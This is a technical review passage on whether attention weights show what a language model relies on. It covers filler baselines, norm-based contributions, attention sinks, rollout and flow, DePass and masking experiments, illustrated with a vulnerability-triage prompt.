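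### Swapping in filler

Another control replaces one block at a time with unrelated text of the same length, measured in tokens, while keeping its label and position. The attention on this filler estimates what any text of that length would receive there. Subtracting it gives the excess due to the content:

$$\Delta_B = m_B^{\text{real}} - m_B^{\text{filler}}$$

The next table applies this to the four-block example, with made-up values for the filler.

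| Block | Real text | Filler | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Control | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| Explanation | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.0 |

The knowledge block receives by far the most attention, but any text of the same length in the same position would have received nearly all of it. The explanation block has the largest excess over the attention expected from its length and position.

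It is unclear whether to subtract or divide. Softmax uses exponentials, so adding a bonus to a score multiplies the weight, which is a reason to prefer ratios. But Hsieh and colleagues found almost the same rank correlation for a log-linear version of their model, which corresponds to ratios, as for the additive version (0.75 and 0.76). In the table, the choice affects whether knowledge is level with code and control or behind them.

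The choice of filler matters because ordinary prose has fewer newlines than source code, and newlines can act as attention sinks. Replacing code with prose therefore changes the number of possible sinks as well as the relevance. For the knowledge block, a better filler would be a catalogue entry for a weakness that clearly doesn't apply, with the same layout and its own code example. This would measure the effect of retrieving the *right* knowledge, but the baseline would include any attention the model gives to security text in general. Random tokens would keep that attention out of the baseline, but they would make the prompt very strange. Using two or three kinds of filler would show how much the result depends on this choice.

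Filler also can't give a fully independent baseline, because attention weights sum to 1. The share that filler receives in the knowledge position depends on how much attention the code and the other blocks draw. A very relevant explanation will reduce the filler's share, so the real knowledge's excess over filler will differ from what it would be beside a poor explanation.

Averaging over block orders and subtracting a filler baseline both help to show whether a block's content attracts attention, but they can remove real reliance along with the bias. If a model tends to base its verdict on whatever comes last in the prompt, VulTriage's explanation may influence the verdict partly because of its position. Either control would hide that part of the explanation's influence, even though it affects every verdict the system gives. To detect it, an analyst would have to compare how much the verdict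 changes when the explanation is removed from the last position and from the first.

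## Does a block with more attention contribute more to the output?

Tests with filler text and rotated block orders can show whether a block's content attracts attention, but not how much the block contributes to the output. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by value vectors, which differ in length and direction. After a few layers, these vectors also contain information from more than one block. A block can therefore receive a large share of attention and contribute little, or contribute mainly through positions in another block.

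### Weight times vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the formula for a head's output at position $i$ so that it separates what each position adds:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ when it enters the head, and $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce its value vector. The transformed vector $f(x_j)$ is what the head would add to the residual stream if position $j$ had all the weight. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length, or norm, of what each position actually adds, $a_{ij} f(x_j)$. They call this norm-based analysis.

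Suppose a head divides its attention among a sink, a token in the knowledge block and a token in the code block.

| Token | Weight | Length of transformed vector | Contribution | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 15% |
| knowledge | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 21% |
| code | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 64% |

The tokens' order by contribution is the reverse of their order by attention weight. Even with the sink excluded, the knowledge token has two thirds of the remaining attention but only a quarter of the remaining contribution.

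Real vectors usually vary less than this. In BERT, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean in an average head, but in the most variable head the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, value vectors with low attention can be much longer than others. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

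### What changes when lengths count

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Judged by attention weight, the model seemed to attend heavily to punctuation and to the separator tokens that mark where a paragraph ends, but these tokens contributed little when measured by norm. Weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators, so heads tended to give more weight to separators with shorter vectors. The correlation for ordinary tokens was only −0.06.

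Common words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. BERT therefore reduced the contribution of common words in a way that attention shares don't reflect. If code models also give brackets and semicolons shorter vectors, the attention on a block of code will overstate what those tokens contribute.

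Kobayashi and colleagues checked norms against human judgement using a German–English translation model and sentences in which people had marked the corresponding words. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest attention weight or the largest contribution, measured by its norm. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% with weights to 25.0% with norms. Averaged over all layers, it fell from 68.5% to 60.4%, but most layers still matched words badly.

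These figures come from matching German words to the English word the model had just read. Matching them instead to the English word the model was about to produce gave an error rate of 83.0% in the layer with the largest contributions. Large contributions in that layer mostly concerned the word just read. Similarly, a block could add a lot to the vector at the answer position without affecting the verdict much.

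### The small vectors of sinks

Attention weight and contribution differ most at attention sinks. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's residual stream vector is far longer than other tokens' from an early layer onwards, while its value vectors are far shorter. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) explains that the sink's value vectors are short because its residual stream points in a nearly fixed direction, which the matrix that produces value vectors maps almost to zero.

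Norm-based analysis should therefore remove much of the distortion that sinks cause in a block's share, but a small vector with a very large weight can still contribute. Su and colleagues describe measurements in which the sinks' combined contribution pointed in nearly the same direction at every query position, in every head where sinks appeared. It acts like a constant that the head adds regardless of the text. If a prompt opens with source code and the first token is a sink, this constant will count as a contribution from the code even though it carries no information about the program.

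Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) argue in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* that this constant matters. In models that take video, audio and text, they found that the sinks' value vectors, though short, had a distinct structure, with a few entries much larger than the rest. They also removed attention heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni. Two heads gave nearly the same average attention to sinks, 0.76 and 0.75. On one set of questions, removing the first raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, while removing the second lowered it by 1.3.

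Removing a head also removes whatever it does with the rest of its attention, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the sink's value vector. Yoo and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, where they rotated the head outputs at other positions towards that vector without changing their lengths. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three sets of questions, and attention to the sink fell. The gains are small, but the results suggest that the vector's direction is useful to the model and that heads attend to the sink partly because doing so adds that direction to their outputs.

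Some sinks also have long value vectors. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a classifier to detect false answers from how much attention the strongest sinks received. The classifier relied most on sinks with long value vectors, which can dominate a head's output. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that these sinks cause the false answers. Still, an analyst who deletes every sink before computing shares may delete some real contributions.

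### Length without direction

A norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a block pushed the model towards its answer or away from it. For a yes-or-no verdict, one could measure the direct push from position $j$ as

$$a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \cdot u$$

where $u$ is the vector that the model uses to score "Yes" minus the one that it uses to score "No". (This ignores the rescaling before the final step.) Suppose that the knowledge token's transformed vector, with length 0.5, has a component of 0.4 along $u$. The code token's vector is six times as long but mostly points elsewhere, with a component of −0.5. The knowledge token then pushes towards "Yes" by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the code token pushes towards "No" by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Knowledge has the larger direct effect after all.

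The rest of the code token's vector may still matter, because later layers can use it. More generally, Yu and Ha (2026) point out in *Warranted Attention* that whether a weighted value vector helps a prediction depends on its direction, the other vectors in the sum, and what later parts of the model do with the result.

Direction also affects how to add up the tokens in a block. If two code tokens add vectors of length 0.3 in opposite directions, the lengths sum to 0.6, but the vectors cancel and the block adds nothing. For a block, it makes more sense to add the vectors first and then take the length:

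$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \in B} \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j) \Big\rVert$$

where $h$ runs over the heads in the layer. Kobayashi and colleagues likewise summed over heads before taking the length when they matched words by layer. Unlike attention weights, these block lengths don't add up to a fixed total, since the contributions of different blocks can also cancel.

### A position holds more than its own token

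Norm-based analysis still assigns each vector to the token at its position, even though earlier layers have mixed in information from other tokens. In VulTriage's prompts, strong attention from the answer to the explanation could therefore partly reflect information about the code that earlier layers mixed into the explanation's vectors.

Brunner and colleagues measured this kind of mixing in BERT, using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each later vector. After the first layer, a token contributed a median of 30.6% to the vector at its own position. This fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, the largest contributor to about 30% of the vectors was a token from another position.

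The original tokens were still easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues call a token identifiable if a learned function can match a later vector to the correct token from the same input. A linear function did this for 93% of tokens in the last layer. So a vector can remain recognizable as "buf" even though most of what influenced it came from other tokens. The 93% is some evidence that positions keep their identity, but it doesn't justify attributing everything at a position to the token there.

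### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the original tokens. The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It multiplies the weights along every path from an input token to the answer and adds up the paths. In matrix form,

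$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\, \tilde{A}^{(\ell-1)}$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ holds the attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $\tilde{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the rollout up to that layer.

Take two layers and three positions. In the upper layer, the answer position puts 0.6 of its weight on the explanation, 0.1 on the code and 0.3 on itself. In the lower layer, the explanation puts 0.7 on the code and 0.3 on itself, while the code and answer positions attend only to themselves. Information from the code can reach the answer directly or through the explanation, so its rollout score is

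$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.52$$

The explanation's score is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The explanation received far more of the upper layer's attention than the code did, but the code's rollout score is far higher.

This calculation leaves out what each position already had in its residual stream. To represent this, Abnar and Zuidema average each attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$:

$$A = 0.5\,W_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,I$$

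where $W_{\text{att}}$ is the original attention matrix. The answer position now gives 0.3 to the explanation, 0.05 to the code and 0.65 to itself. One layer earlier, the explanation gives 0.35 to the code and 0.65 to itself. The code's score becomes 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.155, and the explanation's becomes 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The explanation is ahead again.

The two calculations use the same attention weights and differ only in their assumption about the residual stream. In this example, the code leads whenever attention gets more than about 60% of the weight. A weight of one half is arbitrary, because the model adds the attention output and the old vector without scaling either one, and the balance between them depends on their lengths, which vary by layer and position. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) replaces the attention weights in rollout with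 scores based on the vectors, so the vectors help to set this balance.

Unlike ablation, rollout also credits information to the block where it originated, even when it reaches the output through another block. In the first calculation, 0.42 of the code's 0.52 arrives through the explanation, so deleting the explanation from the prompt would remove that path too. The explanation's own score of 0.18 therefore doesn't show that including it makes little difference.

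### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the most that can flow through the pipes between it and the answer. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so a path with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 carries at most 0.3, rather than their product, 0.18.

In the three-position example, the path between the answer and the code through the explanation has pipes with capacities of 0.6 and 0.7, so it can carry only 0.6. The direct path carries another 0.1, for a total of 0.7. The table compares the methods.

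| Method | Code | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the upper layer | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rollout, attention only | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Rollout, averaged with the identity | 0.155 | 0.195 |
| Flow, attention only | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Flow, averaged with the identity | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Attention flow ranks the code first under both assumptions, though only narrowly under the second. Abnar and Zuidema's method computes the flow for each token separately, as if the whole network were available to it, so the scores can add up to more than 1 and aren't shares of a whole.

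### How well they predict the effect of removing a word

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word with an "unknown" token, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared those changes with the three kinds of attention scores. The table gives the average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

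| Scores up to layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in that layer | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the middle layers, ordinary attention was useless as a guide to which words mattered, while rollout and flow became more accurate with depth. But ordinary attention in the first layer did about as well as rollout or flow at their best. This makes sense because information from different positions hasn't mixed yet. It isn't a general reason to use the first layer, though, since most of the relevant computation may happen later in a larger model.

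Abnar and Zuidema also tested the methods on sentiment classification with a compact version of BERT, this time comparing the scores with gradients. The final-layer correlations were all low, at 0.09 for ordinary attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

### Early tokens win in decoders

Both of those models let every position attend to every other, but decoders don't. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this restriction would bias rollout and flow towards the start of the text, and suggested correcting for the number of positions that can receive attention.

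Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, show how severe the bias can be. A path from an input token to the answer can stay where it is or move later in the text at each layer. With $L$ layers and a token $k$ positions before the answer, the number of possible paths is

$$\binom{k+L-1}{L-1}$$

In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer has 28 paths, and a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Most of these paths are extremely weak, but rollout adds them all up.

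Jin and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model on lookup tasks and questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt, they replaced each of 12 chosen tokens with a similar one and measured how much the answer's score changed. In 383 of 384 prompts given to the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest. Rollout's rank correlation with distance from the answer ranged from 0.54 to 0.91 across datasets.

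Applying these methods to VulTriage would therefore give the source code a large advantage just because it comes first. Flow might rank the four blocks in order of appearance, at least per token, regardless of what the model relied on.

Jin and colleagues propose scoring each token by its best path only. They define the resistance of each link as 1 divided by its weight, after averaging with the identity, and add up the resistances along a path. A token's score is 1 divided by its lowest total, so one very weak link can give a path a low score. In the three-position example, the explanation scores higher than the code because its best path has a resistance of 4.9, while the code's best path, which goes through the explanation, has a resistance of 6.2.

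The scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effects of replacing tokens, and they beat rollout and flow on all nine datasets. The effects of two different replacements for the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so the scores could not have done much better. For the token that contained the answer, the best path led directly to the answer position in 94% to 100% of prompts.

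This is mildly encouraging for ordinary attention shares, since it suggests that a strong direct link from the answer position can identify the relevant token, at least in simple retrieval. But the experiments replaced single tokens, mostly in prompts of a few hundred tokens or fewer, and didn't test whether the scores can rank whole blocks.

### Carrying the vectors forward

Rollout uses attention weights without the value vectors, so an attention sink counts in full even if its value vector is small. It also ignores the feed-forward sublayers, which can amplify, cancel or transform a block's contribution. Its scores, like norms, are never negative, so they can't show whether a block made the output more or less likely.

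Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) also point out in *DecompX* that rollout, even with better weights, reduces what one position passes to another to a single number, although a vector contains many kinds of information. If the explanation collects both a buffer's size and some variable names from the code, and a later head retrieves only the size, a single weight between the code and the explanation can't show which one was retrieved. DecompX instead splits each vector in a BERT-style model into one part per input token and carries the parts through the layers.

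Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, do this for models that generate text. The method starts by giving each token its own component, which is the token's initial vector at its own position and zero everywhere else. One could also use a component for each block. DePass then repeats the model's calculation with these components:

1. At each normalization step, it multiplies every component by the scaling factor from the original run.
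2. In each attention sublayer, it applies the original weights, value matrices and output matrices to each component separately. The effects of value vectors, including their direction, carry over automatically.
3. In each feed-forward sublayer, it keeps the original output of every neuron and divides that output among the components, with more going to those that match the neuron's input pattern better.
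4. At the end, it multiplies each component at the answer position by the vector that the model uses to score a possible next token.

The last step gives every input token a positive or negative score, and these scores add up to the logit, which the model converts into a probability. In one example, the model completes a sentence about an artist in Berlin with "Germany". The word "capital" contributes 5.27 and "Berlin" contributes 3.48, while most other words contribute about 1 or less.

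Hong and colleagues compared DePass with rollout, two simpler attention scores and three gradient methods on Llama 2 13B. When they masked the tokens each method ranked highest, the probability of the correct answer fell substantially more with DePass. When they kept only the highest-ranked tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. The scores therefore seem better at finding tokens the answer needs than at finding a small set that is enough to produce it.

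They also used DePass to find misleading text. They gave models a question along with false information, traced which tokens contributed most to an internal signal of untruthfulness, and masked 30% of the misleading tokens. On one dataset, Llama 2 7B answered 57.5% of questions correctly with no added information, 10.2% with the false information, and 43.1% after the masking. With an earlier method that chose tokens using only the vectors at their own positions, it answered 25.7% correctly. DePass did better than this method for all six models on that dataset, but for only four of the six on another.

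### Adding up exactly isn't the same as being right

The DePass scores sum exactly to the logit, but that doesn't guarantee they are divided correctly among tokens. For the feed-forward step, Hong and colleagues chose to divide each neuron's output among components using a softmax over their match scores, so a component with a score of zero still gets a share. In a 2,000-token prompt where one token scores 5 and the rest score 0, the relevant token gets only about 7% of the neuron's output. If the prompt were instead divided into five components (four blocks and the remaining text), a component that scores 5 would get 97% when the others score 0. The paper compares some other rules, but its main tests of token scores used prompts of only a sentence or two, so it's unclear how well the method works on long prompts.

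Freezing the attention weights is a bigger limitation. A block can influence the answer by changing where the model attends, and DePass doesn't count this influence. If a catalogue entry about buffer overflows makes the model attend to a copying call, DePass counts the information that then flows from the call as the code's contribution. In the sentence-pair model that Vashishth and colleagues tested, a method that froze the weights would give the second sentence a score of zero, because that sentence could affect the prediction only by changing the attention weights.

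Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, address this with a method called UNPACK. It works backwards from the answer and, at each head, divides credit equally among the information that shaped the query, the key and the value. A block can then get credit for directing attention, although the equal split is assumed rather than measured in the model.

Their results also show that a large contribution can have little to do with the task. They tested GPT-2 on sentences in which two people go to a shop, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Earlier experiments had established which heads matter for this task. Some components in the first layer received a lot of credit, but they received just as much on similar sentences that didn't pose the problem. By contrast, the components known to matter in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the traced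 sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often on those sentences. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer components to a constant that the model adds regardless of the task. A block's contribution could behave in the same way. If the knowledge block pushes towards "Yes" just as strongly when its catalogue entry has nothing to do with the code, the size of that push is weak evidence that the model used the entry.

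## What happens when attended context is hidden or attention is moved?

Attention weights, norms and traced contributions describe a calculation the model has already done. Researchers test whether a block mattered by running the model again with the block hidden, or with extra attention directed to it, and checking whether the answer changes.

How much a mask hides depends on which positions it applies to. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) stops only the answer position of a vision-language model from attending to the question. The tokens between the question and the answer can still attend to the question and pass its content to the answer, so the paper treats the result as the effect of the direct link only. Allchin instead stops every position outside a prompt block from attending to it, in every layer, so none of the block's content can reach the answer.

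### Records with a known answer

For the lookup tasks described earlier, Allchin trained tiny models with six layers and 10.7 million parameters. Each of the 32 blocks holds a record pairing a key with a value, and the model has to give the value for the key at the end of the prompt.

When only one record had the right key, attention and masking nearly always picked out the same block. In all 200 examples Allchin checked, overwriting a record with filler gave the same result as masking it, so the changes weren't a side effect of masking.

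Even here, the rest of the attention was hard to interpret. Allchin trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and found the smallest set of blocks that covered 90% of each copy's attention at the answer position. The overlap between two copies' sets (the blocks they shared, divided by all the blocks in either) averaged only 0.38, compared with 0.79 for the sets of blocks that mattered in Allchin's masking tests. The copies relied on mostly the same records but spread their remaining attention differently, which is a reason not to read much into small attention shares.

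The query position also affected accuracy greatly. Allchin trained small selectors to imitate the models' attention, then hid all but the selector's few highest-ranked blocks. On prompts four times as long as those in training, accuracy was 64% when the selector imitated attention at the answer position, but 9% when it imitated attention combined over every position and layer. Choosing blocks at random gave 10%. Most of the combined attention goes to nearby tokens, which obscures the attention used for retrieval.

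### Overwritten facts

When later records overwrote earlier ones, the blocks covering 90% of the attention always included an obsolete record. But these sets contained 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, compared with about 1.5 that mattered under masking, and sets that large could easily include an obsolete record by chance. The three most attended blocks provide a stricter test, and they still included an obsolete record in 70% to 99% of examples, depending on the training run.

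Allchin proposes that attention retrieves every record with the right key, and later layers identify the current one. If so, attention picks up obsolete records too but rarely misses the current one. Selectors trained to imitate attention gave 93% accuracy, the same as selectors trained on the correct records. Attention was therefore reliable evidence of whether the current record mattered, but not of whether the obsolete ones did.

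### Chains of records

Chains are harder because the model has to follow three linked records to reach the value. Four of the five copies learned to do this almost perfectly. Hiding any one of the three records changed their answers 64% to 95% of the time.

For these four copies, Allchin kept the three blocks with the most attention at the answer position and hid the rest. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 98%, depending on the training run and on how the heads were combined. Selectors trained to imitate the copies' attention reached 37% (the one mentioned earlier), 98%, 48% and 93%, while those trained on the correct records always scored at least 99%. The copies had the same architecture and training data, and their ordinary accuracy did not indicate which ones had informative attention.

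Keeping more blocks didn't reliably help. For the worst copy, keeping eight blocks instead of three lowered accuracy from 41% to 26%, because the extra blocks were distractors rather than the missing middle record.

Another version of the experiment shows what went wrong. Allchin let the model process the whole prompt normally and limited only the answer position to its three most attended blocks. Accuracy was then 96% to 100% for every copy. Attention at the answer position correctly showed what that position needed, but it did not show that earlier positions had already used the middle record and passed on the result.

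The missing step does show up in the attention weights. Allchin's "backward trace" starts at the answer position, works back through the layers, and gives each position the strength of its strongest path to the answer. Keeping only the three blocks that the trace scored highest gave 90% to 99% accuracy on chains, while rollout, which adds up all the paths, gave 24% to 99%. But on the overwritten facts, the trace's top three blocks included an obsolete record in 91% to 100% of examples. The trace can't show that the model discounted the information along a path.

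### Overwritten facts in pretrained models

Allchin repeated the test on ordinary language models, using sentences such as "The code for NARO is 4821." Each prompt had 16 records, three of which gave a value for the name in question. Only the last of these three was current. The model chose its answer from a list. The table shows the results for 400 prompts. The last column leaves out prompts in which an obsolete record came first, because the first record contained an attention sink.

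| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers changed by hiding the current record | Correct answers changed by hiding a random record | An obsolete record got more attention than the current one | Same, without sink cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23% | 100% | 29% | 83% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 100% | 3% | 72% | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 100% | 0% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 100% | 1% | 43% | 29% |
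| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 1% | 72% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 100% | 5% | 45% | – |

For the models that could do the task, masking clearly showed that their answers depended on the current record and not on a random one, and that the current record was enough on its own. Attention gave a much less clear result. If attention ranked the three competing records at random, at least one of the two obsolete records would rank above the current one two thirds of the time. Yi's attention did no better than this, even though Yi answered every question correctly.

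The sink accounts for some of the mismatch. In the two larger Qwen models, the first record received the most attention in all 2,000 examples that Allchin used to train selectors. When Allchin added a sentence before the records, the sink moved off the first record, so that record had received the attention because of its position rather than its content.

Correcting for the attention sink at the first record made attention far more useful for identifying the records the models relied on. With only the two most attended records visible, Qwen2.5-3B kept 50% of its correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B kept 70%, and Yi kept 37%. When Allchin ignored the first record and kept the next two, the figures rose to 95%, 95% and 92%.

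Models with similar attention patterns can rely on the attended context to different degrees. An obsolete record received more attention than the current one about as often in Gemma as in Qwen2.5-7B (45% and 43%), but Gemma answered only 56% of the questions correctly. When only the current record was visible, it answered all of them correctly. The obsolete records had been leading Gemma to wrong answers, while they had little effect on Qwen's answers. Allchin gives no sink-corrected figure for Gemma, so the two models' attention may be less similar than it appears.

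### Two-step questions in pretrained models

The pretrained models also answered questions that required combining two of the 16 records. Qwen2.5-7B solved 95% of these, Yi 90% and Qwen2.5-3B 81%. For the questions each model had solved, Allchin hid all but the two records that a method ranked highest. The table gives the percentage of answers that were still correct.

| Records kept | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Yi-1.5-9B |
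|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Most attention, heads combined | 34% | 34% | 48% |
| Rollout | 21% | 25% | 21% |
| Backward trace | 34% | 33% | 67% |
| Most attention from one selected head | 72% | 76% | 87% |
| The correct two | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Attention combined over heads was only slightly better than chance for the Qwen models, and rollout was no better than chance for any model. The backward trace, which had worked well on the tiny models' chains, kept both correct records in at most 10% of cases. Its better result for Yi came mostly from keeping the record with the answer, which Yi could sometimes use without the other record.

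The attention sink may again explain part of this failure. The rule keeps the top two records without excluding the first one. If the first record always takes one of the two places, both correct records can survive only when one of them comes first, which happens in one prompt out of eight. No method that combined heads kept both more often than that. Results with the first record excluded would help separate the effect of the sink from the effect of combining heads.

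A single head did much better, so averaging hides useful heads, but finding one requires evidence from outside the attention weights. Allchin used 200 other questions, each with the records in four different orders, and chose the head that, at the answer position, most consistently gave the most attention to one of the two correct records. Allchin got the same head for all three models when choosing from masking results instead of the known answers. Even so, the chosen head kept both records in only 39% to 71% of cases. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, it raised accuracy only from 68% to 78%.

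Most of these tests use artificial prompts and require attention to pick out a few records from many, which is harder than ranking four blocks. Allchin's results on ordinary text are similar but less pronounced. Allchin used 16-sentence passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia, and altered the answers so that models couldn't rely on memory. Masking one sentence at a time identified the annotated evidence in 92% of examples. Allchin then used a selector to choose two sentences to keep. Accuracy was 47% when the selector was trained on the masking results and 35% when it was trained on attention, compared with 64% for the full passage.

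### Hiding a passage from the answer options

On reading-comprehension questions, a block can also have much of its influence before the answer position. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came first, followed by the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last, about the same as with no passage.

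Ok and Lee argue that when the passage comes last, the model processes the options without access to it. The final position can attend to both the passage and the options, but has to compare them in one go, using option vectors that contain nothing about the passage. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, as this explanation predicts.

A more direct test kept the passage first and blocked only the attention from the options to the passage. On RACE-H, a set of questions from Chinese high-school English exams, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 58.8%, close to the 61.0% it scored with the passage last. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the same mask lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 93.7%, probably because the model already knew many of the answers.

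The RACE-H result is good evidence that attention from the options to the passage matters. Accuracy fell by 23 points when Ok and Lee masked it, even though the final position could still attend to the passage. An analyst who computed shares only at the final position would miss this attention from the options. In VulTriage's prompts, the closing instructions could similarly gather information from the four blocks.

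The average over all 21 models fell from 69.3% to 42.5%, but this drop is harder to interpret. Ok and Lee describe it as consistent across model families, but their results for individual models show average drops of 40 points for Qwen and only 11 to 13 for Llama and Gemma. On SciQ, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97.8% to 24.5%, which is chance level for four options, although it scored about 93% with the passage last. Hiding the passage can't explain this drop, so the mask must have disrupted something else. Qwen models don't add a start token, so the masked stretch may have included the attention sink at the beginning of the prompt. The Llama and Gemma results are therefore more trustworthy.

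Ok and Lee also computed each passage's share of the total attribution, using gradient times input. The passage got 80% when it came first and 34% when it came last. The drop is in the right direction, but 34% is high for a passage whose removal made almost no difference to accuracy. Gradient-based shares can evidently mislead in the same way as attention-based shares.

The effect of blocking attention depends on the layer as well as the position. *METER* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B could identify causal relations described in a text, and blocked attention from the answer options to the evidence. Blocking it in the first 24 layers cut accuracy from 82.7% to 57.9%, while blocking it in all the later layers had no effect. Attention from the options to the evidence in those later layers could therefore be substantial without affecting the answers. This is a reason to doubt Tang and colleagues'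 suggestion that structural information is more useful near the decision because it receives relatively more attention in later layers. The comparison is rough because their "late" group starts at layer 21 of a different model.

### Large and small shares with the same effect

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* measured Gemma 2 2B's attention to three kinds of added context while the model labeled abusive comments, and also masked each kind. The first was an instruction rewritten in ordinary words. The second was the virtual tokens described earlier. Attention to them peaked at 25% and fell to 2% by the final layer. The third came from prefix tuning, which gives every layer its own learned keys and values to attend to. These drew 52% of the attention at first and 94% by the final layer.

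With 1,000 training examples, the virtual tokens raised the F1 score from 0.61 to 0.80, and the learned prefix raised it to 0.81. Blocking access to either one removed its whole benefit. If attention shares measured reliance, the prefix should have mattered far more than the virtual tokens, especially by the final layer. The comparison is rough because the models used to measure attention had different numbers of learned vectors and weren't exactly the ones behind these average scores. The paper sensibly calls its attention profiles descriptive and uses masking to show that the model depended on the added context.

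The rewritten instruction gives stronger support for using attention as evidence of reliance. Attention to it fell mainly on the task statement and the format rule, and most of its benefit also came from format, since about 85% of the improvement over the original instruction disappeared when the researchers ignored the order in which the model listed its labels. The model may therefore have attended to the format rule because it used that part. The masking results can't confirm this because the researchers hid the whole instruction at once, which lowered accuracy to slightly below that of the original prompt. Hiding the format rule and the labelling criteria in the middle separately would test it.

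### Pushing attention towards a block

Instead of hiding a block, researchers can raise its attention and see whether its influence grows. The usual method adds a constant $c$ to the block's scores before the softmax. If the block's share at a head was $p$, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{c}}{p\,e^{c} + 1 - p}$$

With $c = 2$, a block with 10% of the attention goes up to 45%.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) used this method on articles, prepositions and punctuation. They suspected that these function words collect information from nearby text and pass it on, so extra attention to them might help a model use more distant context. They applied the same constant in every layer and head of four models, and confirmed that its highest setting raised average attention to function words by 16% to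 24%.

| Model | Parameters | Effect of extra attention to function words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | no significant effect |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | no significant effect |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at long ones |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | up to 5 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that function words matter because of the information in their vectors. The experiment usefully goes beyond correlations, but its results are weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. They tested the Llama models with only two random seeds each, and they call the harm to the larger model preliminary. None of the models was trained to follow instructions. They also checked the rise in attention only for words five tokens away, but many null results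 are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where attention may not have moved as intended.

The change in attention was also small, with the average weight on a function word rising only from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014. At its highest setting, the method multiplies a function word's weight by 7.4 before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. If function words already had about 80% of a single head's attention, their final weight would rise by only 20%, though averaging over heads and changes in later layers complicate this calculation. It isn't surprising that such a small shift, spread over relevant and irrelevant function words alike, had little effect.

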